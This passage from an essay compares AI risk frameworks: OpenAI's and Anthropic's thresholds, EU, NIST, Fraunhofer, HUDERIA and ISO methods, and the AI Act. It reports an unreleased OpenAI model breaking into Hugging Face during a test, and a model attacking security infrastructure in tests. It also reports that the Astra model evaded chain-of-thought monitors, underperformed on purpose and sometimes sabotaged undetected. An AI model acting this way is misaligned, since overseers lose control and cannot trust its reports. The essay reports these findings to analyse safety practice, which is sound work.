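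OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. It describes this slowdown as partly a response to an incident in July, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards.

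Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a basic weakness of capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards only for capabilities the company has noticed.

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the text again before any of its models reached Critical. It announced a rewrite on 18 August, when it already suspected that Astra had reached Critical, and two weeks later it assessed the model against the version 2 criteria. The order matters because the halt in version 2 ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI writes itself and version 2 does not define.

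OpenAI gives several reasons for thinking Astra's safeguards are sufficient. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models worked on very hard or impossible tasks and had an opportunity to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Besides refusals, OpenAI uses classifiers and account monitoring to detect misuse. But *Path to Astra* gives no pass mark for any of these tests, so a reader can't tell whether a refusal rate of 80 percent would have stopped the release.

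OpenAI at first opened advanced cyber work only to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Most users therefore get a very capable model without its most dangerous functions, and no one has to argue that its usefulness makes up for its cyber risk. However, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

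### Better aligned but harder to monitor

The published findings on Astra also include a trade-off that no threshold covers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. But it is harder to monitor. Monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and Astra has more control over this text and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

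OpenAI takes the decline in monitorability seriously but points out that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely overall to break security and safety rules. This reasoning treats better alignment as partly making up for worse monitorability, but the framework doesn't specify how much improvement in alignment would offset a given loss of monitorability. The two findings also aren't independent, because a low number of flags is less reassuring if the model has become better at avoiding them. A week after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

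Undetected underperformance could also hide a model's capability and make the model appear to be below the High threshold. Version 2 calls for tests that overcome underperformance or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

### When a threshold is hard to rule out

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an AI research threshold called AI R&D-4. It added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Under its policy at the time, a model that crossed the threshold needed an "affirmative case", in which Anthropic would identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

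Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for any future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to handle a doubtful threshold. It takes extra analysis, but it makes the model's safety depend less on whether a subjective judgement falls just above or just below a line. It also shows that a threshold on one dimension can lead to work on another, since a finding about research ability led to an assessment of misalignment.

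Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, likewise gives separate findings on weapons, AI research and misalignment. A customer who wants to know whether Opus 5.5 is safer than Astra would have to compare the findings one by one, and the two companies define their thresholds differently.

### Acceptable singly and together

Separate thresholds do not set a limit on total risk. If a company accepts a 1 percent annual chance of catastrophe from each of four independent risks, it accepts a 3.9 percent chance that at least one occurs in a given year. With ten such risks, the chance is 9.6 percent. Adding a category makes a framework look more thorough, but if the limit for each category stays the same, it also increases the total risk the company accepts.

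The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this in principle. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. For each of the code's four systemic risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not reached. The signatory may also use estimates of the risk or of the model's tendency toward certain behavior. It then applies these criteria with a safety margin to decide whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable, and may go ahead only if they all are.

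A model could therefore pass on each of the four risks and still fail on overall risk. But the code has no formula for overall risk, so developers have to describe and justify their own method. One company could add up the probabilities, while another could conclude that four acceptable risks must be acceptable together. Averaging, as in the dashboard built on the code's four risks, would be a poor method, because the chance that at least one risk occurs is at least as high as the chance of the most likely one, and an average is usually lower.

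### Moderate skills that combine

Some risks also make each other worse. Suppose an attack without human help has two parts, breaking into a network and then working inside it for days. If success at one part is independent of success at the other, a model that manages each in 40 percent of attempts completes 16 percent of attacks, while a model that manages the first in 70 percent and the second in 10 percent completes only 7 percent. If safeguards are required when either skill reaches 50 percent, they apply to the second model but not to the first, which is more dangerous.

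OpenAI recognised in 2023 that its categories were "likely to interact with each other" and said it had grouped some risks for efficiency. Version 2 describes one such interaction, in which a model with High cyber capability that can also act alone for long periods might get around monitoring and isolation, weakening OpenAI's control over every other risk.

OpenAI's framework handles combinations of abilities with conditional rules instead of scores. Acting alone for long periods is a "research category", which has no High or Critical level. If a model has this ability and is also High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. If a model can undermine its safeguards, the argument for those safeguards must account for this, but only once a tracked category is High. Moderate cyber skill combined with moderate autonomy therefore triggers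 no extra requirements. A rule for dangerous combinations, like the pattern layer in New South Wales, could cover such cases without a general formula.

Whether the gap matters depends on how the harm comes about. Chin classifies weapons risk as linear, meaning that one capable model can lead fairly directly to the harm. A threshold on that capability suits this kind of risk. But in complex systems, several minor failures can combine into a disaster even though every component seems to work. Chin recommends analysing the whole system in these cases.

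### Competitors and the moving baseline

Companies still make trade-offs when they decide how strong safeguards must be once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

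Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Suppose the annual chance of a severe attack is 2 percent, and releasing a model with weak safeguards would raise it to 5 percent, an increase of three percentage points. If a competitor has already released a similar model and raised the chance to 5 percent, releasing this one might add only half a point. The same model with the same safeguards now looks acceptable, even though a severe attack has become more likely.

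This argument has some merit, because strict safeguards achieve less if an attacker can use the other company's model, and they still inconvenience honest users. OpenAI's last condition also prevents two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other in turn. But the least careful developer still determines how far the others may relax their safeguards, even if it has made no commitments itself.

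For its capability thresholds, OpenAI measures biological and chemical assistance against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, so competitors' later releases don't make a new model look less helpful to an attacker. If the baseline moved each year, a series of models could each add a little assistance without any of them reaching the High threshold.

Anthropic's current policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate. This is weaker than a duty to pause, because competition will often give the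 company a reason to continue.

Benefits have a smaller role in OpenAI's text. The Safety Advisory Group tries to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This resembles a lexicographic rule that puts adequate safety first and convenience second. Under it, the company has accepted new monitoring whose overhead Constantin puts at roughly 20 percent of computing power. But the text does not define "sufficiently" numerically, so leaders keen to release a useful model can let its benefits influence what they consider sufficient, and outsiders would not see the trade-off.

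### A weighted sum of frameworks

The December 2025 assessment tested how much these documents commit companies to. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations and reasons. The criteria belong to four dimensions, and for each dimension the researchers compared the median company with a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopts the best practice found anywhere among the twelve:

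| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, to 34 percent for Anthropic. These scores predate Anthropic's rewrite.

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, often for using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Nobody can check whether a company's thresholds are in the right place without knowing what risk it accepts. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, which have no threshold in this design until somebody adds a category. The assessment also criticises measuring risk relative to competitors, because standards could then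 fall across the industry.

Companies mostly kept their discretion over serious steps such as a pause, using phrases like "may consider." California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but commitments worded this way are hard to violate. Independent checks were rare, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The researchers acknowledge that they scored the presence of commitments and not their quality, that scoring involves judgement, and that companies may not do what they have written. Their method is also compensatory, meaning that a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another, whereas the frameworks they score mostly avoid such a rule. The four peer ceilings average 53.75 percent, almost exactly the overall ceiling, so the dimensions seem to have about equal weight. If so, a company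 with the best governance practices and nothing on identifying, analysing or treating risks would score about 19 percent, which is above the median, even though its auditors and committees would have no thresholds to enforce.

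## Weighing dimensions case by case

A company that sets thresholds decides how much risk it will accept on each dimension before it tests a model. Other frameworks leave this decision to the people who assess a particular system. These frameworks list what to examine, but assessors must decide how much a good result on one dimension should offset a bad result on another. A welfare agency can then treat fairness as vital for benefit claims and as minor for sorting post, which none of the fixed formulas in the comparison of twelve frameworks allowed. The drawback is that the verdict depends more on who does the weighing.

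### Trade-offs in the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations in any sector, is probably the best-known framework of this kind. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable, safe, able to withstand attacks, protective of privacy, and fair. People should also be able to understand its output, and to find out how it was built and who is responsible for it. Validity and reliability are necessary for trustworthiness, so strong privacy can't make up for software that doesn't work.

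The framework gives no rule for combining the characteristics. NIST says organisations should balance them according to the context of use, which suggests that one can make up for another. But it also says trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is close to the maximum rule, and a passage on documentation describes residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks. If the ratings of the agency's two designs stand for residual risk, Design B is better when judged by the weakest characteristic, Design A is better when judged by the sum, and balancing could favour either. NIST probably didn't mean these phrases as formulas, since elsewhere it defines residual risk as whatever remains after treatment. Even so, an assessor who wants a particular answer can cite the passage that supports it.

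NIST calls some combinations undesirable: highly secure but unfair systems, accurate but opaque ones, and inaccurate ones that are secure, private and transparent. Design A resembles the secure but unfair system. That counts against buying Design A, but the agency can't conclude from it whether Design B is good enough.

The framework separates measuring a trade-off from deciding how to resolve it. Suppose the agency's engineers find that removing all data about claimants' districts halves the wrongful flags in one district but also cuts the share of faulty claims the software finds from 60 to 55 percent. NIST wants organisations to make such measurements because they give managers a traceable basis for a decision, but it adds that these analyses "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". The answer depends on the values at stake in the context, and the organisation should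 reach it in a transparent and justifiable way.

NIST also does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. It says organisations should follow the law and the norms of their sector, and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where there are none. The framework's one threshold is that if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risks. But the organisation decides whether a harm is severe.

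Executives take responsibility for the decisions. Experts who did not build the system should help assess it, and the organisation should consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". This condition is circular, because an agency that tolerates a lot of unfairness has, by its own standard, less need to ask claimants how much unfairness they would tolerate. The framework also lists advocacy groups and affected people among those who can promote discussion of trade-offs, but they have no vote on the result.

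### The revision and a financial alternative

According to a notice above the web edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), a revision is in progress, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. No new version has appeared yet. The fairness characteristic may remain, but the 2023 text also calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk, under a heading on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST deletes that part, the revision will affect who weighs the characteristics.

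NIST can also narrow assessors' freedom through profiles, which apply the framework to one setting, such as hiring. A concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure came out in April 2026, according to NIST's home page for the project, *AI Risk Management Framework*. Profiles still start from the user's own risk tolerance, so two hospitals could follow the same profile and accept different risks.

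A separate NIST draft, open for comment since October 2026, would combine risks differently, by having organisations express each one in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare it with any other risk to the enterprise. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes the draft as a guide to aggregating technology risks, including cybersecurity, privacy and "super intelligence", the term US agencies must now use for AI in official communications (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

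This puts different kinds of risk on a common scale, but the scale measures harm to the organisation. If the welfare agency wrongly delays a family's money, the harm to the agency is a possible lawsuit or bad headline. Harm to claimants who never complain would hardly count, unless the agency treats fair treatment as part of its mission and quantifies it.

### Working through the Fraunhofer catalogue

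Fraunhofer's AI Assessment Catalog also relies on judgement, but it tells assessors in which order to make their judgements. It has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control (whether people can understand their role and step in), transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessment has four steps:

1. For each dimension, the assessors rate the need for protection as low, medium or high, according to the harm that a failure could do in this use. If the need is low, they explain why and can skip the detailed examination.
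2. They divide each remaining dimension into risk areas and set objectives for each area, with criteria for telling whether the system meets them.
3. They document the measures taken and the evidence, including the metrics they have chosen, and argue from these that the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. They look across the dimensions for conflicts and reach an overall verdict.

The welfare agency could apply this to its two designs, either of which might be used to sort post or to select benefit claims. This example omits autonomy and control, assuming both designs leave the same decisions to officials. The catalogue has no universal pass mark, so suppose the agency requires a rating of 2 or lower where the need for protection is high, and 3 or lower where it is medium.

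| Dimension | Need when selecting claims | Need when sorting post | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | High | Low | 5 | 3 |
| Reliability | Medium | Medium | 2 | 3 |
| Data protection | Medium | Medium | 2 | 3 |
| Transparency | Medium | Low | 2 | 3 |
| Security | Medium | Medium | 2 | 3 |

For sorting post, both designs pass. Design A is better than Design B on all three dimensions that the assessors examine in detail, so the agency can choose it without setting any weights.

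For selecting claims, Design A falls three points short of the fairness needed, and Design B falls one point short. Because the need for fairness is high, the agency should buy neither until Design B is fairer. If the need were only medium, Design B would pass and the agency could buy it.

So far the method works like a set of thresholds that depend on the use. The harder judgements come when the engineers try to fix Design B. To find out which groups the software flags too often, they need to know where claimants come from, which the agency doesn't record. Collecting this information for everybody would raise the data protection risk from 3 to 4, above the limit. The engineers could instead ask for volunteers and delete their data after the test, which would keep the rating at 3. But volunteers may differ from other claimants, so the evidence for better fairness would be weaker. The assessors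 then have to decide whether it is enough to lower the fairness rating to 2. The catalogue doesn't settle this, and sensible people could disagree about it.

The first step also strongly affects the result, because a dimension rated "low" is not examined in detail. Fairness matters in sorting post, for example, if the software often sends letters in other languages to the wrong desk, because the people who wrote them then wait longer for their money. This is easy to overlook, but an assessor who has to give reasons for a "low" rating might think of it, whereas nobody is prompted to do so when a spreadsheet just applies a multiplier of 0.10.

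### The four elements of HUDERIA

HUDERIA assesses risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) sets it out, and the Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted it on 28 November 2024. It isn't legally binding, and both public bodies and companies can use it. It has four elements:

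- Context-based risk analysis: assessors describe the system, look for risk factors in its purpose, design and deployment, map the possible impacts, and decide how much further work the system needs.
- Stakeholder engagement: they consult people whom the system may affect, especially those who are vulnerable or have little influence over its design.
- Risk and impact assessment: they examine in detail how each harm could come about and how serious it would be.
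- Mitigation plan: they decide on safeguards and on remedies for people who suffer harm, and review these as the system changes.

Users may change the order of the elements or apply only some of them. They can leave out stakeholder engagement, so an agency can weigh harms to claimants without consulting any of them.

Assessors describe each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Scale is how serious the harm is, and scope is how many people it affects and how long the effects last. Reversibility is how far people can return to their earlier situation. Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity. A wrongful flag by the claims software might lead to both a late payment and a lost home. The agency can pay arrears with interest, but it may be unable to get a family its old home back.

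The methodology also draws attention to exposure, the share of a group that suffers the harm, using the example of a model for allocating public benefits. Suppose Design A handles 100,000 claims a year, 5,000 of them from people with foreign-sounding names, and wrongly flags 500 of those and 1,900 of the others. Most of the 2,400 people wrongly flagged belong to the majority, but exposure is 10 percent in the minority and 2 percent in the majority. An assessor who recorded only the total, or the overall rate of 2.4 percent, would miss this unfairness.

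### From variables to a decision

The Alan Turing Institute's earlier proposal added up gravity, number of people affected and likelihood. The adopted text instead suggests that users consider establishing their own method, which could be a calculation, a risk matrix or a set of qualitative rules. For human rights, the method may take account of both grave harms to a few people and slight harms to many, but the user decides how many slight harms equal a grave one. For democracy and the rule of law, it may give particular attention to effects that are widespread and long-lasting.

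Assessors then triage each system, with three main outcomes. If the system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, or its impacts would be insignificant, the assessment can end. If the system is incompatible with human rights, the organisation doesn't build or use it, and the assessment also ends. If serious impacts are possible, assessors may be justified in carrying out the remaining elements of the assessment, in whatever depth suits the case.

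Read literally, the "or" in "insignificant or unlikely" means that a system could skip the detailed assessment if it is unlikely to cause harm, even if that harm would be grave and permanent. The Australian tool is stricter if its current matrix, like the earlier one, never rates a severe harm as low risk. A careful HUDERIA user can set the same limit, but the methodology doesn't require it.

Triage also includes a list of "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all. One is whether existing methods would solve the problem better, given the risk that AI would add. The welfare agency's inspectors already checked one district harder than the rest, so the software's bias should be compared with theirs.

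The Council promised a second document, the HUDERIA model, with practical tools for each element. *HUDERIA* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, reports that the model was approved in 2026. The entry describes adaptable tools, including resources for the context-based risk analysis, and mentions no formula for combining the four variables. A compulsory formula would also fit poorly with the methodology, which lets the authorities or the project team choose between qualitative and quantitative methods.

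### What the ISO standards ask for

Two international standards take a similar approach. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risks and builds on ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management. It advises organisations to consider, when they set their risk criteria, how they will account for combinations and sequences of several risks. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) covers assessments of how an AI system affects people and society, and advises organisations to set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses and to document their findings. Both are non-binding guidance and neither supplies an aggregation rule, so an organisation could follow either standard using a maximum rule, an average or a group discussion.

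### Measurement trees

Assessors can also combine measurements mathematically, using rules chosen to suit the case. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a NIST paper, proposes doing this with measurement trees. The data are the leaves of the tree. Each node above them represents a concept, such as fairness, and summarises the nodes directly below it using a rule that the designers choose and record. The rule can be a mean, a maximum or something more complicated, and it can differ from node to node.

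In a small example from the paper, four data points have the values 1, 3, 2 and 2. One node summarises the 1 and the 3, and another summarises the two 2s. If every node takes the mean, both nodes are 2 and so is the root, the single node at the top. If every node takes the maximum, the nodes are 3 and 2 and the root is 3. The grouping also affects the root. If the 1 is on its own and the other three values are together, taking means gives nodes of 1 and 2.33, and the root falls to 1.67.

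The welfare agency could build a tree with fairness on one branch and the mean of the other four dimensions on the other. With a maximum at the root, Design A scores 5 and Design B scores 3. With a mean at the root, they score 3.5 and 3. For sorting post, the agency might drop the branches and average all five ratings, which gives Design A the better (lower) score, 2.6 against 3.0. Readers can see from the trees that fairness has its own branch in the first case and a fifth of the weight in the second.

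Greenberg and colleagues also compare trees that have the same shape and the same rules, where each rule produces values that can be put in order. They prove that one such tree ranks no higher than another when its value is no higher at any node. This is dominance applied at every level, so it can't rank Design A against Design B, because each is better at some nodes. Anyone who wants a winner has to compare only the roots, and so rely on the rules that someone chose for the nodes below.

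### The ARIA pilot

NIST tried the trees in its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which tests AI applications with real users as well as scripted prompts. The pilot covered three applications built on language models: a travel planner, a tool that discusses television programmes without giving away the plot, and a meal planner. 19 field testers used the applications normally, and 51 red teamers tried to make them fail. Experts annotated 196 sessions. The researchers converted all answers to a 0-to-10 scale, where higher means riskier.

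The top node of each tree took the maximum of three scores, one each for scripted tests, red teaming and field testing. The lower nodes took means, or sometimes medians in field testing.

| Application | Lowest of the three scores | Highest of the three, which is the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 (scripted tests) | 2.88 (red teaming) |
| Television tool | 2.29 (scripted tests) | 4.29 (field testing) |
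| Meal planner | 2.80 (field testing) | 6.30 (scripted tests) |

For each of the three applications, a different kind of testing produced the highest score, so a developer who ran only scripted tests would have missed the worst result for two of them. Averaging at the root would lower the meal planner's score from 6.30 to about 4.2.

The 6.30 may be too high, however. Greenberg and colleagues point out that it comes from small samples and that the scripted prompts may not resemble how people really plan meals. When the root takes the maximum, a score like this becomes the overall score unchanged. The means lower down can instead understate risk. Several annotators recorded that the travel planner had broken its guardrails, the limits on what it may do, yet its overall risk came out low. The averages combine broken guardrails with wordy answers and unnatural dialogue, so good marks on those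 questions can offset a broken guardrail.

The trees let designers choose a different rule for each use, which answers the criticism that fixed rules ignore context. But the pilot hardly tested this, since it used the same set of rules for travel, television and meals. It also covered only one dimension, validity and reliability, so it didn't test trade-offs between dimensions such as fairness and privacy. The researchers warn against using the scores to rank models, because the trees don't yet represent uncertainty. They list weighted combinations as future work.

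Designers also can't determine from a tree which rule suits a given use. Someone has to decide to give fairness its own branch, and the record will include that decision but not necessarily a good reason for it.

### When two teams disagree

Two teams can follow any of these methods correctly and reach opposite verdicts on the same system. In the Fraunhofer example, a team that rates the need for fairness as high rejects Design B for benefit claims, while a team that rates it as medium accepts the design on the same evidence. Claimants in neighbouring regions could then get different protection for no reason they would recognise. A supplier could also look for lenient assessors.

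There seems to be little direct evidence on how often this happens, because that would take a study in which several teams assess the same system independently. The ARIA pilot offers a hint. In field testing, both the users and the expert annotators judged the applications, and the published averages imply the following scores:

| Application | Users' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| Television tool | 5.00 | about 3.6 |
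| Meal planner | 2.03 | about 3.6 |

The experts found the two applications about equally risky, while the users found the television tool more than twice as risky as the meal planner. Part of this gap may come from the questionnaires, since the two groups answered different questions, but the choice of whom to ask matters. Experts also disagree with each other on much narrower tasks. In NIST's study of software flaws, experts sometimes ranked the same two flaws in opposite order, although they had only one kind of risk to consider. Teams have more opportunities to differ when they must judge the need for protection on each of six dimensions and the conflicts between them.

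Defenders of case-by-case assessment can reply that written reasons make the disagreement visible. An auditor who compares the two reports on Design B would see that the teams agree on the ratings and the evidence, and differ only on how much protection claimants need from unfair flagging. The auditor can then ask each team to defend that one judgement. Under a fixed formula, a team that cares less about fairness could rate the unfairness as a 2, and its disagreement would look like a finding about the software.

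This is a good reply, but it depends on someone reading the reasons. NIST's framework calls for extensive documentation, yet organisations use it voluntarily and can keep the documents to themselves. The Council of Europe recommends publishing HUDERIA findings "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the organisation with the most to lose from publication. Canada publishes the answers behind its formula, so outsiders can challenge a Canadian score more easily than a well-argued but unpublished report.

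Reasons can also be written after the decision. A manager who has already chosen Design A can have a competent writer produce a report explaining why fairness matters less in this case. An auditor can check whether the evidence in the report exists and supports the ratings, but will find it much harder to show that "medium" was the wrong level of protection unless there is a published profile for that use, or earlier cases, to compare it with.

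An agency could gauge how serious the problem is by having two teams assess some of its systems independently. If they agreed on nine systems out of ten, the agency would have some grounds for trusting a single team with the rest. If they agreed on only six, it would know to send doubtful cases to a second team, and it could see from the written reasons where the two teams had disagreed.

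## Setting risks against benefits and rights

Two teams that weigh a system differently still work under the same law, and the law can rule out some trade-offs before either team starts. Suppose diagnostic software finds more cancers than doctors do but misses some that the doctors would have found. There are three common positions on whether a hospital may use it:

- Benefits can outweigh risks. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation takes this position, with some limits.
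- The developer must reduce each risk as far as feasible, and the risk that remains must be acceptable. Article 9 of the AI Act takes this position for high-risk systems.
- Some rights aren't open to exchange, however much other people would gain. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows proportionate limits on most rights, but no limit may touch a right's essence.

### Benefits against risks in medical devices

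The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 requires a benefit-risk determination, an analysis of all the benefits and risks that matter for a device's intended use. The risks must be acceptable "when weighed against the benefits to the patient". This is a compensatory rule, since a large enough benefit can make a serious risk acceptable.

Manufacturers must also reduce risks as far as possible, which the regulation defines as reducing them "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) illustrates the definition with an electrosurgical unit. Lowering the unit's power reduces some risks, but the manufacturer doesn't have to lower it so far that the unit is no longer effective.

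The rule can also be stricter than a duty to reduce risk. A device may fail to meet it even after its manufacturer has reduced the risk as far as possible, because the benefits are too small to justify the risk that remains.

### Article 9 from draft to final text

In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission borrowed the phrase "as far as possible" from the rules for medical devices but left out its definition. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take this to mean that developers couldn't count the benefits lost by reducing a risk. The Commission had already objected in 2010 to a standard for medical devices that let manufacturers consider costs, and the revised guidance left no room for "economic considerations" in Europe. Certification bodies then reported uncertainty about where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a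 separate document.

The other EU institutions changed the wording:

| Version | How far the developer must reduce risks | Test for the risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | "As far as possible" | "Judged acceptable", for each hazard and overall |
| Council, 2022 | As in the proposal, but only for risks that design or information can reasonably mitigate | As in the proposal |
| Parliament, 2023 | "As far as technically feasible" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" |
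| Adopted Act, 2024 | "As far as technically feasible", with the Council's limit on which risks count | "Judged to be acceptable", for each hazard and overall |

Parliament also wanted developers to weigh safeguards against the system's potential benefits, and to involve outside experts and stakeholders where relevant. The adopted article contains neither provision. The advice to involve experts and stakeholders remains in a recital, which explains the law but imposes no duty.

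Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the residual risk from each hazard to be acceptable, so a low privacy risk can't offset an unacceptable risk of discrimination. The overall residual risk must also be acceptable, but neither Article 9 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a formula for assessing it.

It also doesn't specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. In practice this will often be the developer, since the Act lets developers certify many high-risk systems themselves. A developer could hardly make that judgment without considering what the system is good for, so benefits are likely to affect the decision even though the text doesn't mention them.

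Fraser and Bello y Villarino would rather have this weighing done openly. They point out that nobody drives at five kilometres per hour, although it would prevent accidents, because cars would then be almost useless. They prefer the rule used in British safety law, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, a developer may omit a safeguard only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose a safeguard costs €3 million and would prevent harm valued at €1 million. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but if "grossly disproportionate" means more than five times the benefit, the developer has to install it. On some readings this multiple rises with the risk, which favours caution about rare but very severe harms.

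Someone still has to choose the multiple, and developers have a commercial reason to prefer a low one. Following good industry practice instead has the same weakness. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that Google cited competition from OpenAI when it announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepts.

### A standard without a risk level

A harmonised standard is meant to set out the details, and developers who follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafters finished a version in December and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. The public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026. The text may still change, since the German enquiry runs until 11 November, according to DIN's German edition, *AI Risk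 Management* (2026).

The draft requires developers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two developers could therefore follow the same text and accept different risks, as with NIST's profiles. The draft has separate procedures for setting the criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk.

An annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is informative, meaning it offers guidance and adds no requirements. That matters because risks to rights are the hardest to judge. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports standards work, notes that many methods exist for defining acceptable risks to health and safety, but methods for other risks are lacking.

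The draft has no separate clause on safeguards that conflict with each other, such as a fairness test that requires more personal data. Developers would presumably handle such conflicts under the draft's general steps for controlling risks and evaluating those that remain. Article 9(4) of the Act requires developers to consider how its requirements interact and to find an "appropriate balance" in meeting them. This permits trade-offs between safeguards but does not specify how much of one may be given up for another.

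Unlike NIST's draft on enterprise risk, the European draft covers risks to people's health, safety and rights, and excludes risks to the organisation itself.

### What adding up risks can hide

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) objects to the choice of level and also argues that calling a harm a "risk" is itself a value judgment, because people avoid dangers but take risks in order to gain something. Regulators then usually ask how to fix a system so that people can use it, and may never ask whether anyone should use it.

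Her argument about aggregation starts from risk analysis's focus on populations. Averages smooth out differences between people, and the "average" person has often been an adult white man, so a rule that looks safe on average can harm anyone who differs from him. Regulators also make trade-offs across society, so they can overlook even an immense harm to one person when the collective benefit is large.

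Suppose the welfare agency's software pays 100,000 honest claimants three days sooner, a gain of 300,000 days, but wrongly stops payments to ten families, who lose their homes. If an analyst counts each lost home as 10,000 days of delay, the harm totals 100,000 days, well below the gain. A figure above 30,000 days would reverse the result. Someone who believes the families have a right to their benefits would reject the calculation at either figure, because on this view the agency may not take their homes to pay other people sooner.

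Kaminski also argues that quantification favours harms that are easy to count, such as identity theft, over harms such as a loss of dignity or autonomy. The draft AI Act required tests against "probabilistic thresholds", and she asks how anyone could apply one to dignity. The numbers that experts do produce can conceal political choices. American regulators once used a factor of one hundred to convert the results of animal studies of carcinogens into limits for people. They based the factor largely on intuition, though it looked scientific.

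Finally, preventing risk does not help the people who are harmed anyway. Most of the laws and proposals Kaminski examined gave individuals no right to contest a decision, and risk regulation often includes no compensation. This matters for any rule that accepts residual risk, because the ten families are harmed by a decision that benefits everyone else.

Kaminski thinks risk regulation may be a good enough fit in many ways and doesn't want to abandon it, but she points to tools it tends to neglect, such as bans, conditional licences and rights to contest decisions. Her argument gives strong reasons to distrust a single total but is less helpful when every option harms somebody. Officials still have to choose, and if the agency keeps its old inspections, which also treated one district worse, other families may lose their homes.

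Legal bans don't entirely remove this difficulty. The AI Act prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, but it makes narrow exceptions where a large enough benefit can justify the interference with people's rights, such as preventing a terrorist attack.

### Weighing one value against another

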